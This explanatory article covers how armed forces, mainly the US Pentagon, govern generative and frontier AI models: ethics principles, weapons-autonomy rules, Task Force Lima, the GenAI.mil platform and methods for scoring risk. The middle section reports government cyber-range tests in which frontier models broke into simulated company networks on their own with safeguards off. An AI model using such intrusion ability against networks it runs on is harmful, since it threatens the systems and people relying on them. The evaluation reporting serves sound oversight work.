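# Oversight of Generative AI and Frontier Models in Defence

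## Generative AI, and how armed forces oversaw AI before it

Oversight of generative AI in defence consists of the rules, tests, approvals and contracts by which governments control how their armed forces use the technology. Generative AI produces new text, images, code or other content from patterns in its training data. Armed forces get most of the models they use from companies that built them for the public, including Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The next year, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) set up a task force to study how it could use such models. By September 2026, Pentagon officials counted 1.7 million people who had used them on the department's own platform.

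Before generative AI, armed forces had ethical principles for AI, legal reviews of weapons, testing routines and, in the United States, a directive on autonomy in weapons. Officials designed most of these measures for systems with a single known task, such as finding vehicles in aerial photographs. They are poorly suited to a generative model that will attempt almost any request.

### How a large language model works

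A large language model is a generative model trained mainly on text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then receives a passage and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The convoy crossed the", for example, it might give "river" 30% and "bridge" 20%. The training software computes a penalty, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, and the model learns grammar, facts and some patterns of reasoning because these help it predict text.

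A second round of training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, and people rate its answers so that further training can favour the kind they prefer. When a user types a question, the model predicts one token, the software adds it to the text, and these steps repeat until the answer is complete. The software usually picks at random from the more likely tokens, so the same question can produce different answers.

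A foundation model is a broadly trained model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and most large language models are foundation models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), prepared with guidance from over 100 independent experts, uses the related term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models available at a given time, so a model loses the label as better ones appear. An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. The model writes a command, such as a search or a line of code, a surrounding program runs it, and the result goes back to the model as new text. An agent's mistake may therefore be more than a wrong sentence in a chat window, because it may already have changed a file or sent a message.

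### Why fluent answers can be false

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace hallucinations partly to the statistics of training. If nothing in the data distinguishes true statements from plausible false ones, a model that imitates the data will produce some false ones. For example, a model can easily predict the format of an obscure officer's date of birth, but it has no pattern from which to infer the date itself.

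Grading then rewards guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with probability *p* of being right scores an average of *p* points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so it should always guess. If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would score an average of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the makers of the main benchmarks to change their scoring, and they doubt that adding separate hallucination tests would be enough. Human raters also often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and training passes this preference on to the model.

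It is unclear how far developers can reduce hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs, though a model could still have a very low error rate on a particular task. The paper also cites evidence that larger models' estimates of their own certainty match their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the safety report. But a model's false sentences are still as fluent as the rest, so an officer cannot identify them from the prose alone.

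### Principles, legal review, testing and authorization

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, gives the full wording. "Responsible" means that personnel exercise appropriate judgment and remain answerable for the AI, and "governable" means that they can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The reliability principle matters most for what came later. It requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and calls for testing within those uses over the system's whole life, so testers have to know what the system is for.

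Legal review of weapons is older than military AI. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Lawyers assess the weapon and its intended use, and a later modification can require a new review.

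Test and evaluation checks whether a military system works as required, before and after it enters service. It starts from a written requirement. Engineers run developmental tests to see whether the product meets its specification, and military users then try it in operational tests under conditions close to those of real missions. Separately, any system on a government network needs an authorization to operate, in which an official formally accepts the risk of running it there. That decision rests mainly on cybersecurity, which covers who can reach the system, what data it holds and how it could be broken into, so an authorized program can still give wrong answers.

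### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive classifies systems by the operator's role, and hardly at all by how advanced the technology is. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further operator intervention. This includes systems that an operator supervises and can stop. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a missile that searched for any tank of a given model would be autonomous, because a model is not a specific group.

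The directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of both kinds. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines and anything that is not a weapon system, so it does not cover a program that summarises intelligence for an officer, even if the officer then orders a strike. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that treating the chain of software behind a strike as a weapon system in its own right would require a new definition. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive.

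Its central standard is that weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the government chose the flexible word "appropriate" because the right level can differ between weapons, domains of warfare and even functions within one weapon. A commander can meet the standard by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually. US policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports.

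Some autonomous weapons must also pass two senior reviews, one before formal development begins and one before fielding. Both require approval from the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The first also requires approval from the under secretary for research and engineering, and the second from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended, that testing has covered realistic conditions and enemy countermeasures, and that lawyers have finished their review. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, targets or environment requires a new review.

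The exemptions from senior review are wide. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need it, and subject to conditions, neither do supervised systems that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against materiel targets such as incoming missiles. Non-lethal, non-kinetic systems aimed at materiel are also exempt. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

DefenseScoop (2023) reports that, according to a Pentagon spokesperson in March 2019, no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. After the directive was reissued in 2023, an official told the outlet that the process had begun but that the details were classified. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review initially went unused because nobody was proposing such weapons or because the exemptions covered them. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the directive shows the Pentagon is serious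 about having a process, but calls it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The US government defends keeping the option open partly on humanitarian grounds, arguing in a 2018 white paper that automated target identification can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians.

### One classifier from requirement to fielding

Suppose an army wants software that marks vehicles in pictures from an unarmed surveillance drone. The written requirement is that the software find at least 90% of vehicles in daylight images taken from a stated range of heights, with no more than one false alarm per ten images. A contractor collects tens of thousands of pictures, pays people to draw a box around every vehicle, and trains an image classifier on most of them. The government keeps a separate set of pictures that the contractor never sees.

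Developmental testers run the classifier on 2,000 of these hidden images, which contain 1,000 vehicles. It finds 930 of them, a detection rate of 93% with a statistical margin of about 1.6 percentage points either way, so even the low end exceeds the requirement. It also raises 120 false alarms, or 0.6 per ten images. The testers then add a batch of snow scenes with 200 vehicles, and the classifier finds only 150. The army can pay for more winter pictures and retrain the classifier, or accept it with a written limit that rules out use over snow.

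In the operational test, image analysts from an ordinary unit work with the classifier during an exercise while opposing troops hide trucks under nets and put out decoys. Testers measure whether the analysts find more vehicles with the classifier than without it, and whether they stop looking where it has drawn no box. Security staff examine the code and the network connections, and an official signs the authorization to operate. Lawyers record that the drone carries no weapon, which also places it outside Directive 3000.09.

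Suppose the army later puts the same classifier into a munition. If an operator picks each truck and the software only guides the munition to it, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs testing and legal review but no senior review. If the munition searches an area and attacks whatever the classifier marks as a military vehicle, it is autonomous and the senior officials must review it. A false alarm that once wasted a minute of an analyst's time could now cause an accident like the example Boulanin (2025) gives in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, in which a civilian bus is mistaken for a military vehicle.

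After fielding, the unit reports errors, and testers run any new version of the classifier on the hidden images and compare its score with the earlier 93%. The routine has weaknesses, since a real enemy will find disguises that the tests did not include. It works as well as it does because a person can check the answer for every picture and because the job can be described in one short sentence.

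### What armed forces use generative models for

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 as a single platform for commercial generative models, starting with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026. Anthropic's Claude did not, because of a dispute over the limits the company wanted on military use. The approved versions can handle sensitive but unclassified data. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official on a plan to put frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks as well.

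Growth has been fast, though the official figures do not agree. The platform passed one million unique users within two months of its launch, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. On 23 June 2026, a notice from the Pentagon's AI office put the total at over 1.6 million (CDAO, 2026). In September, the deputy under secretary James Mazol gave a total of 1.7 million out of 3 million personnel and said about half a million of them seemed to use generative AI nearly every day, as Harper reports. Yet the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had already spoken in June of 1.5 million people using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop (2026), and Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in one week, which is higher than Mazol's total since launch. The officials were probably counting different things, and none of the figures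 measures the quality of the platform's answers. It is safest to conclude that more than half the workforce has tried the platform and that a much smaller group depends on it.

Much of the work is office work. ChatGPT's military version is meant for document-heavy tasks in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and staff can set it up to handle repeated tasks such as travel forms. Officials have used the platform to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). In June the AI office moved its search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents onto the platform. Programmers also use generative models, and the Pentagon's guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). By the CDAO's count, personnel had also deployed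 hundreds of thousands of agents by June.

Other uses are closer to combat. Court filings in June 2026 revealed that a government version of Grok ran inside the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI platform for intelligence and targeting, during the war with Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven supported strikes with more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. These figures are for Maven as a whole and do not show how much Grok contributed.

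Generative AI inside weapons was still mostly a prospect when Boulanin surveyed its possible uses in April 2025. It could generate training images that a classifier lacks, such as the snow scenes in the example above, although some researchers have found that synthetic data can make models worse. It could also describe how people and objects in a scene relate to each other, turn spoken orders into instructions for a robot, or replan a mission when conditions change. Boulanin judged the technology immature and brittle for such work, but models have improved a good deal since.

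The armed services' written rules for everyday use differ from test requirements. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) opened GenAI.mil to all Marines, civilian staff and contractors on government equipment. The order barred classified information, health records and personally identifiable information from the platform. It warned that the tools "may produce inaccurate, biased, or incomplete information". It set no accuracy threshold and gave no list of tasks. Each user must verify an output before using it officially and is accountable for the results.

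## Why generative and frontier models get separate rules

An order with no accuracy threshold and no list of tasks would have made little sense for the vehicle classifier. Older oversight assumes that a system has one stated purpose, that testers know its training data, that its version stays fixed, that its outputs can be scored, and that its supplier builds it to order. A general-purpose model breaks each of these assumptions to some degree.

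### Five assumptions and an intelligence chatbot

Suppose a headquarters gives its intelligence staff a chatbot that runs on a commercial model. Each morning an officer pastes in the forty reports that arrived overnight and asks for a one-page summary.

The chatbot's stated purpose is to summarise reports. By the second week, one officer asks it to translate an intercepted message, and another asks which of the depots in the reports to strike first. It answers both in the same confident tone, although the testers checked only its summaries. Officers could not have put the vehicle classifier to new uses in this way, because it had no way to accept a question.

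The classifier's testers knew that their hidden images were not in its training data, but developers of commercial models rarely describe their training data in full. It includes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. Testers who use old, declassified reports therefore cannot be sure that the model was not trained on them, along with historians' accounts of what happened next. A high score might then reflect memory more than skill. Boulanin adds that models' dependence on internet data increases the risk of tampering by adversaries.

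New versions come out quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, then GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a test campaign that began in the summer could end with a report on a model two releases old. The chatbot may also behave differently after the supplier edits its standing instructions or the headquarters connects a new database, even if the model stays the same.

The classifier was simple to score because it either found a vehicle or missed it, but forty reports have no single correct summary. Suppose one report says that a source of unknown reliability expects a brigade to move north on Tuesday, and the summary says only that the brigade will move north on Tuesday. Every name and date is right, but the warning about the source is missing. Testers can split a summary into separate claims and have analysts check each one against the reports. If a page contains 25 claims,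 each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that the whole page is right is about 60% (0.98²⁵). Omissions are harder to score because experienced analysts may disagree about which ones matter.

The last assumption is that the supplier builds to the military's order, as the classifier's contractor did for the army. The company behind the chatbot designs its model for a public market, decides when to retire a version, and may attach conditions to its use, as Anthropic did. If the summaries keep omitting warnings about sources, the headquarters can complain, reword its instructions or switch suppliers, but it can rarely require the company to build a different model.

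Engineers can make the chatbot's purpose and version about as stable as the older classifier's. They can wrap the chatbot in software that accepts only reports and returns only summaries, and they can run a frozen copy of the model if the supplier allows it. But the staff then lose the flexibility that made a general model attractive, the frozen copy falls behind newer models, and the training data and the scoring remain as difficult as before.

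### Task Force Lima

The Pentagon's first organised attempt to deal with these problems was Task Force Lima, which Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up in the department's AI office, the CDAO, on 10 August 2023. Her memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of CDAO Generative AI and Large Language Models Task Force* (2023), describes generative AI as able to produce content with detail and apparent coherence that once required a human author. The task force's five objectives were to speed up promising projects, connect scattered research efforts, evaluate solutions across everything from doctrine and training to facilities, teach responsible use, and coordinate with other agencies, foreign partners, universities, civil society and industry.

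Its first product was interim guidance for internal use, which a spokesperson described to DefenseScoop (*New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*). The guidance banned no tools outright. Each part of the department was to document the risks of each use, justify the risks it accepted and plan how to reduce the rest. Staff could enter only material approved for public release into public chatbots, and they remained accountable for any decision they made with AI's help. Existing legal, cybersecurity and operational policies stayed in force, and the armed services could add stricter limits.

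The task force then spent 12 months analysing hundreds of workflows and sorted the possible uses into 15 areas, according to an official quoted by DefenseScoop. Some were close to combat, such as command and control and decision support. MeriTalk also lists weapons development, uncrewed systems and cyber operations. The administrative areas included finance, human resources and healthcare information, according to Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*.

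These 15 areas were candidates for trials. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* names no use as ready for general deployment. It describes widespread opportunities that still needed experiments, and calls on leaders to deploy generative AI only where it is well suited to the job. The closest thing to an endorsement was an earlier comment by the task force's commander, Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, who told DefenseScoop that public chatbots were useful for first drafts of documents and other non-operational work.

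The summary lists hallucination, the difficulty of explaining outputs, security weaknesses and limited test methods as technical obstacles. Even the most advanced trials were short of computing power. The task force also wanted more research on classification by aggregation, in which facts that are harmless separately become secret when combined. This applies directly to the intelligence chatbot, because the summaries it writes combine facts.

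Task Force Lima objected to the existing rules largely because they were too slow. Procurement designed around hardware hindered continuous testing and maintenance, and the security problems of generative AI changed faster than network authorization could keep up. The task force therefore recommended provisional authorizations for language models on the main cloud services, department-wide authorizations, and test teams embedded in trial projects. It also wanted to expand NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, two secured military platforms, so that staff would not leak information into public chatbots. Separate rules can thus speed up approval as well as tighten limits, and officials who agree that such rules are needed may disagree about which they should do.

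The Pentagon closed the task force in December 2024 and handed its findings to a new AI Rapid Capabilities Cell. MeriTalk put the cell's initial funding at about $100 million over two fiscal years, including $35 million for trials of frontier AI. The trials were to cover four of the 15 areas, two in warfighting and two in administration, according to an article on the Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing website. General access through GenAI.mil, which opened a year later, superseded the plan for selective trials.

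### An uncertain tool and a security hazard

Lima's technical worries were mostly about a tool that might fail at its job. Boulanin gives two examples from weapons. Software that turns a commander's spoken order into a plan could misread the order and send a weapon into territory it was supposed to avoid. A machine that talks to people on the battlefield could handle some languages badly and miss an attempt to surrender. Armed forces can test the model on the task, restrict the tasks it is used for and have people check its output. Better models should make these failures rarer.

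A frontier model's capabilities can also make it dangerous. The clearest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests such models before and after release. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

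AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results from a much harder range. Zero Energy represents the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak route, so each model had to find its own way in.

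GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These results do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in twenty. Even so, the change since April is large. Both Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

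Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. No security team was watching the network, so the results don't show whether the models could avoid detection. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them login credentials. OpenAI says it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards, and it reserves a more permissive version for approved security users.

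Results were less one-sided when the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" tier. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% on the three lower tiers. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, since breaking into one simulated company is a different task from finding new flaws in a range of real products. Together, they indicate that the model is a serious threat to many networks but can still fail against the hardest targets.

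The setup error makes the British test more relevant to armed forces in one respect, because an AI agent on a military network also starts inside, with some access but no administrator's password. Officials who authorize such an agent therefore need to consider what it could break into from inside the network, as well as how an outsider could break in. Zero Energy can't be used to estimate how likely such an attack is, because a military network should have active defenders and the deployed model would normally have its safeguards on.

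Buyers cannot easily avoid hacking ability by ordering a model for another purpose. AISI sees cyber skill increasingly as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomous work, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A headquarters that picks the best available model for its summaries may therefore also get strong hacking ability. By contrast, a small model that the army trained only to summarise might omit every warning about a source without threatening the network. The small model needs better testing on its task, whereas the frontier model needs restricted access and containment even if its summaries are excellent.

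### Where to draw the line

A separate rule needs a definition of what it covers. Lima's remit was based on technique, covering generative AI and large language models in particular. A rule based on technique is easy to apply because purchasing staff can usually tell whether a product generates text or images. But it is a poor guide to danger, since it would cover a feature that finishes sentences in emails and miss a targeting program that only sorts images. It is also unclear whether the rule would cover the vehicle classifier if the contractor trained it on artificial snow scenes.

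Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, provides a more precise dividing line. A common estimate is 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 counts about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate the adjustments to the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the act exempts systems made exclusively for military use. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

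Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they train it, and regulators can apply the threshold without a hacking test. But compute is only a proxy for ability, because better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, and training compute excludes the work a model does while answering. AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts, none of which would have changed its training compute.

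Measured capability is a more direct indicator of danger. OpenAI gives a model its top "Critical" rating for cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Governments can set capability thresholds too. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that lets the National Security Agency determine when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

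Capability tests can become too easy, though. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time it was used. The institute also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long human experts need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Tests can also understate what a model can do, and AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling".

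The word "frontier" is also a problem because it is relative. A rule that covers only the most capable models of the day stops covering a model once rivals overtake it, even though it is as capable as before. A fixed capability threshold avoids this problem but covers more models every few months, including downloadable ones that no supplier can recall. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026 that anyone can download. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber skills level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

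The remaining option is to regulate by use. Lima's interim guidance did this when it called for a record of each use case's risks, and so do the assessments that Congress ordered in section 1533 of its annual defence act. The same chatbot then faces light checks for travel forms and strict ones for target lists. This approach depends on somebody knowing what the uses are, and many of GenAI.mil's users will think of uses that no office has assessed. A list of approved uses also does not limit the underlying model's hacking ability, which is the same whether the user asks about travel or targets.

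A capability threshold therefore suits the security hazard, and assessment by use suits the uncertain tool. Compute can help decide which new models to test first. Technique is the weakest of the four criteria, but the easiest for a unit without technical staff to apply.

### The case against separate rules

The main objection to separate rules is that harm depends on how people use a system. A false sentence that wastes an hour in a travel form could get someone killed in a target folder. A simple classifier inside an autonomous munition is more dangerous than a frontier model that drafts press releases, but a rule based on technique would require the extra paperwork for the frontier model.

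Existing duties also apply to the use of these models. The law of war binds commanders whatever software their staff used, secrecy rules cover chatbots as they cover email, and analysts answer for reports issued under their names. Lima's interim guidance took much the same position. With a second set of rules, staff may have to work out which set governs a mixed system, and suppliers have a reason to describe their products in whatever way attracts less scrutiny.

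Definitions also become outdated. Guidance from 2023 about chatbots and first drafts is of little use for agents that attack a network for 15 hours. The June order allows an agency to update a definition by issuing a new determination, but that makes it harder for armed forces and suppliers to predict which rules they will face.

In a Lawfare article that the newsletter Daily Planet summarises, Sullivan calls military AI an "abnormal" technology because strategic competition rewards early adoption, other people often bear the consequences of experiments, and secrecy limits outside scrutiny. These points are persuasive, but they apply to the vehicle classifier as much as to a chatbot, so they support stricter oversight of all military AI rather than separate rules for generative models.

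The best reason for giving generative and frontier models separate rules is that one model serves many uses, and its flaws affect all of them. Suppose ten offices use ten separately built programs, each with a 5% chance of containing a particular flaw. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten offices have the flaw is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If the offices share one model with the same 5% chance, the probability is 5%. The average number of affected offices is one half in both cases, but a flaw in a shared model affects either all ten offices or none.

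Shared flaws also undermine cross-checking. If an intelligence summary, a planner's draft and a lawyer's memo all come from the same model, all three can misread a source in the same way, and a commander may take their agreement as confirmation. Assessing each use separately could miss this, because each office would see only its own document. A central team can look for the flaw once and warn everyone, which is a good reason to test the model itself as well as its uses.

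Existing duties still apply, but a general-purpose model can make them harder to carry out. An officer who must verify a summary of forty reports must either read all forty, which cancels most of the time saved, or trust the summary. Existing duties were also not written for software that can attack the network it runs on, so the case for separate rules is strong for this security hazard. The case is weaker for everyday errors because, although central testing can reveal that a model tends to drop warnings about sources, the harm from a missing warning depends on what the commander does with the summary.

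## Estimating the risk of a model with no fixed purpose

A risk estimate combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The army could estimate both for the vehicle classifier, which had one use. A chatbot used both to summarise reports and to rank targets has no single failure rate or severity of harm. The Pentagon's main public method for assessing such models is a toolkit that its AI office, the CDAO, published in December 2024.

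### The generative AI toolkit

CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes a toolkit that puts into practice an earlier Pentagon memorandum on generative AI. It is a version of the November 2023 Responsible AI Toolkit, which is named after the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe, lawful and trustworthy. The CDAO kept most of the older toolkit's structure, changed some questions and added 33 tools for problems specific to generative AI. Project leaders work through the new toolkit in order, from the first idea to everyday use.

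Suppose the intelligence staff take their chatbot through these steps. They start with a prescreening guide, which helps them decide whether generative AI suits the need. If they only wanted to find every report that mentions a certain bridge, ordinary search software would be cheaper and more reliable, and they could stop there. Otherwise they describe what the chatbot will do, who will use it, whom a mistake could harm, what data it needs and which official is responsible for it. They also choose a measure of success and compare it with how well people do the job today.

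The team then lists possible harms and judges how likely and how severe each one is. For example, a summary might omit a warning that a source is unreliable. For each harm, the team chooses a countermeasure, such as linking every sentence in the summary to the report behind it, and a way to test whether it works. The team revisits the list during testing, deployment and use.

The team finishes with a record of risks and countermeasures, but the chatbot still needs an authorization to operate. The CDAO calls the toolkit a technical resource for a "federated approach", in which the central office writes guidance and the armed services and agencies carry it out. Those services and agencies can go ahead with a project, restrict it or drop it.

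### Scoring likelihood and severity

Defence engineers usually score risks on a matrix. The one below comes from MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's general standard for system safety, and a team can apply the same logic to a chatbot. "Catastrophic" includes any death and any loss of $10 million or more, while "negligible" includes losses below $100,000. The likelihoods cover an item's whole service life.

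| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

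In procurement programmes, the score determines who may accept the risk. A program manager can accept low or medium risks, serious risks go to the program executive officer above them, and high risks go to the service's senior acquisition official.

Suppose the chatbot drops a crucial warning from one summary in 10,000, and that such an omission could get a soldier killed. Counted per summary, the omission is remote and the risk is serious. But the headquarters produces one summary each working day, or 250 a year, so the chance of at least one such omission in a year is 1 − 0.9999²⁵⁰, or about 2.5%. Counted per year, the omission is probable and the risk is high. If a thousand headquarters use the chatbot, they can expect about 25 omissions a year in total. The obvious unit for counting a missile's risk is the single missile, but a shared model has no such obvious unit because it is one item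 with 1.7 million users.

For software, MIL-STD-882E replaces likelihood with how much control the software has over the hazard, because engineers can rarely determine the failure probability of a single software function. Programs that only inform an operator rank near the bottom of this scale. The intelligence chatbot would therefore need less rigorous checks than software that acts by itself, even if officers acted on its summaries without reading the reports.

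### Whether the toolkit is still in force

The toolkit is guidance, so it never bound projects as Directive 3000.09 does. The Pentagon does not appear to have withdrawn the toolkit, but the toolkit's position has weakened. The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, puts speed first and aims to field new frontier models within 30 days of their public release. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the strategy leaves out the ethical use of AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that it also directed the CDAO to bring existing AI guidance into line with the strategy's orders.

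*Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, still describes Responsible AI as the Pentagon's approach, so the January strategy did not abolish it. But the office responsible for it had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because officials were busy with the generative AI toolkit. The toolkit is optional in practice, and parts of it are out of date. An early question refers teams to GAMECHANGER, a policy search tool that the CDAO planned to retire on 26 June 2026.

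GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, between June and August 2025. Six said they had identified the project's operational risks and four said they had not. Four said that none of the project's requirements matched the tenets of Responsible AI. Eisner (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the projects included weapons. Ten selected projects cannot represent the whole department, and the answers predate the January strategy. Still, a team cannot score risks it has not identified. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that the Marine Corps reported Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, where a team handling secret reports would need them.

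### Uses and answers that no team has scored

A list of harms covers only the uses its writers thought of. The intelligence team's list has an entry for missing source warnings but none for an officer who asks the chatbot which depot to strike first. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI use cases by February 2026, and officials told GAO the true number was probably higher. A team could add "staff use the chatbot for something else" to its list, but it could not judge how severe the harm would be without knowing the use.

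The likelihood of failure is difficult to judge when an output has no agreed right answer. If two experienced analysts grade the same 1,000 summaries as acceptable or unacceptable and disagree about 50, the failure rate could differ by up to five percentage points depending on who grades them. A claimed rate of one in 10,000 would therefore mean very little. The testers could instead count only clear errors, such as an invented place name or a wrong date. This gives a usable number but excludes omissions and misplaced emphasis, which may do more harm.

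### How many clean trials a low failure rate takes

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as a failure, testers need very many trials to show that failures are rare. Suppose they give a model *n* independent tasks and it fails none. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the *p* at which that chance is 5%, because a model with any higher rate would have had a more than 95% chance of failing at least once.

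Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. A hundred clean trials show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. To show a rate below one in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 clean trials. If the model fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and they need roughly 47,000 trials for the same claim.

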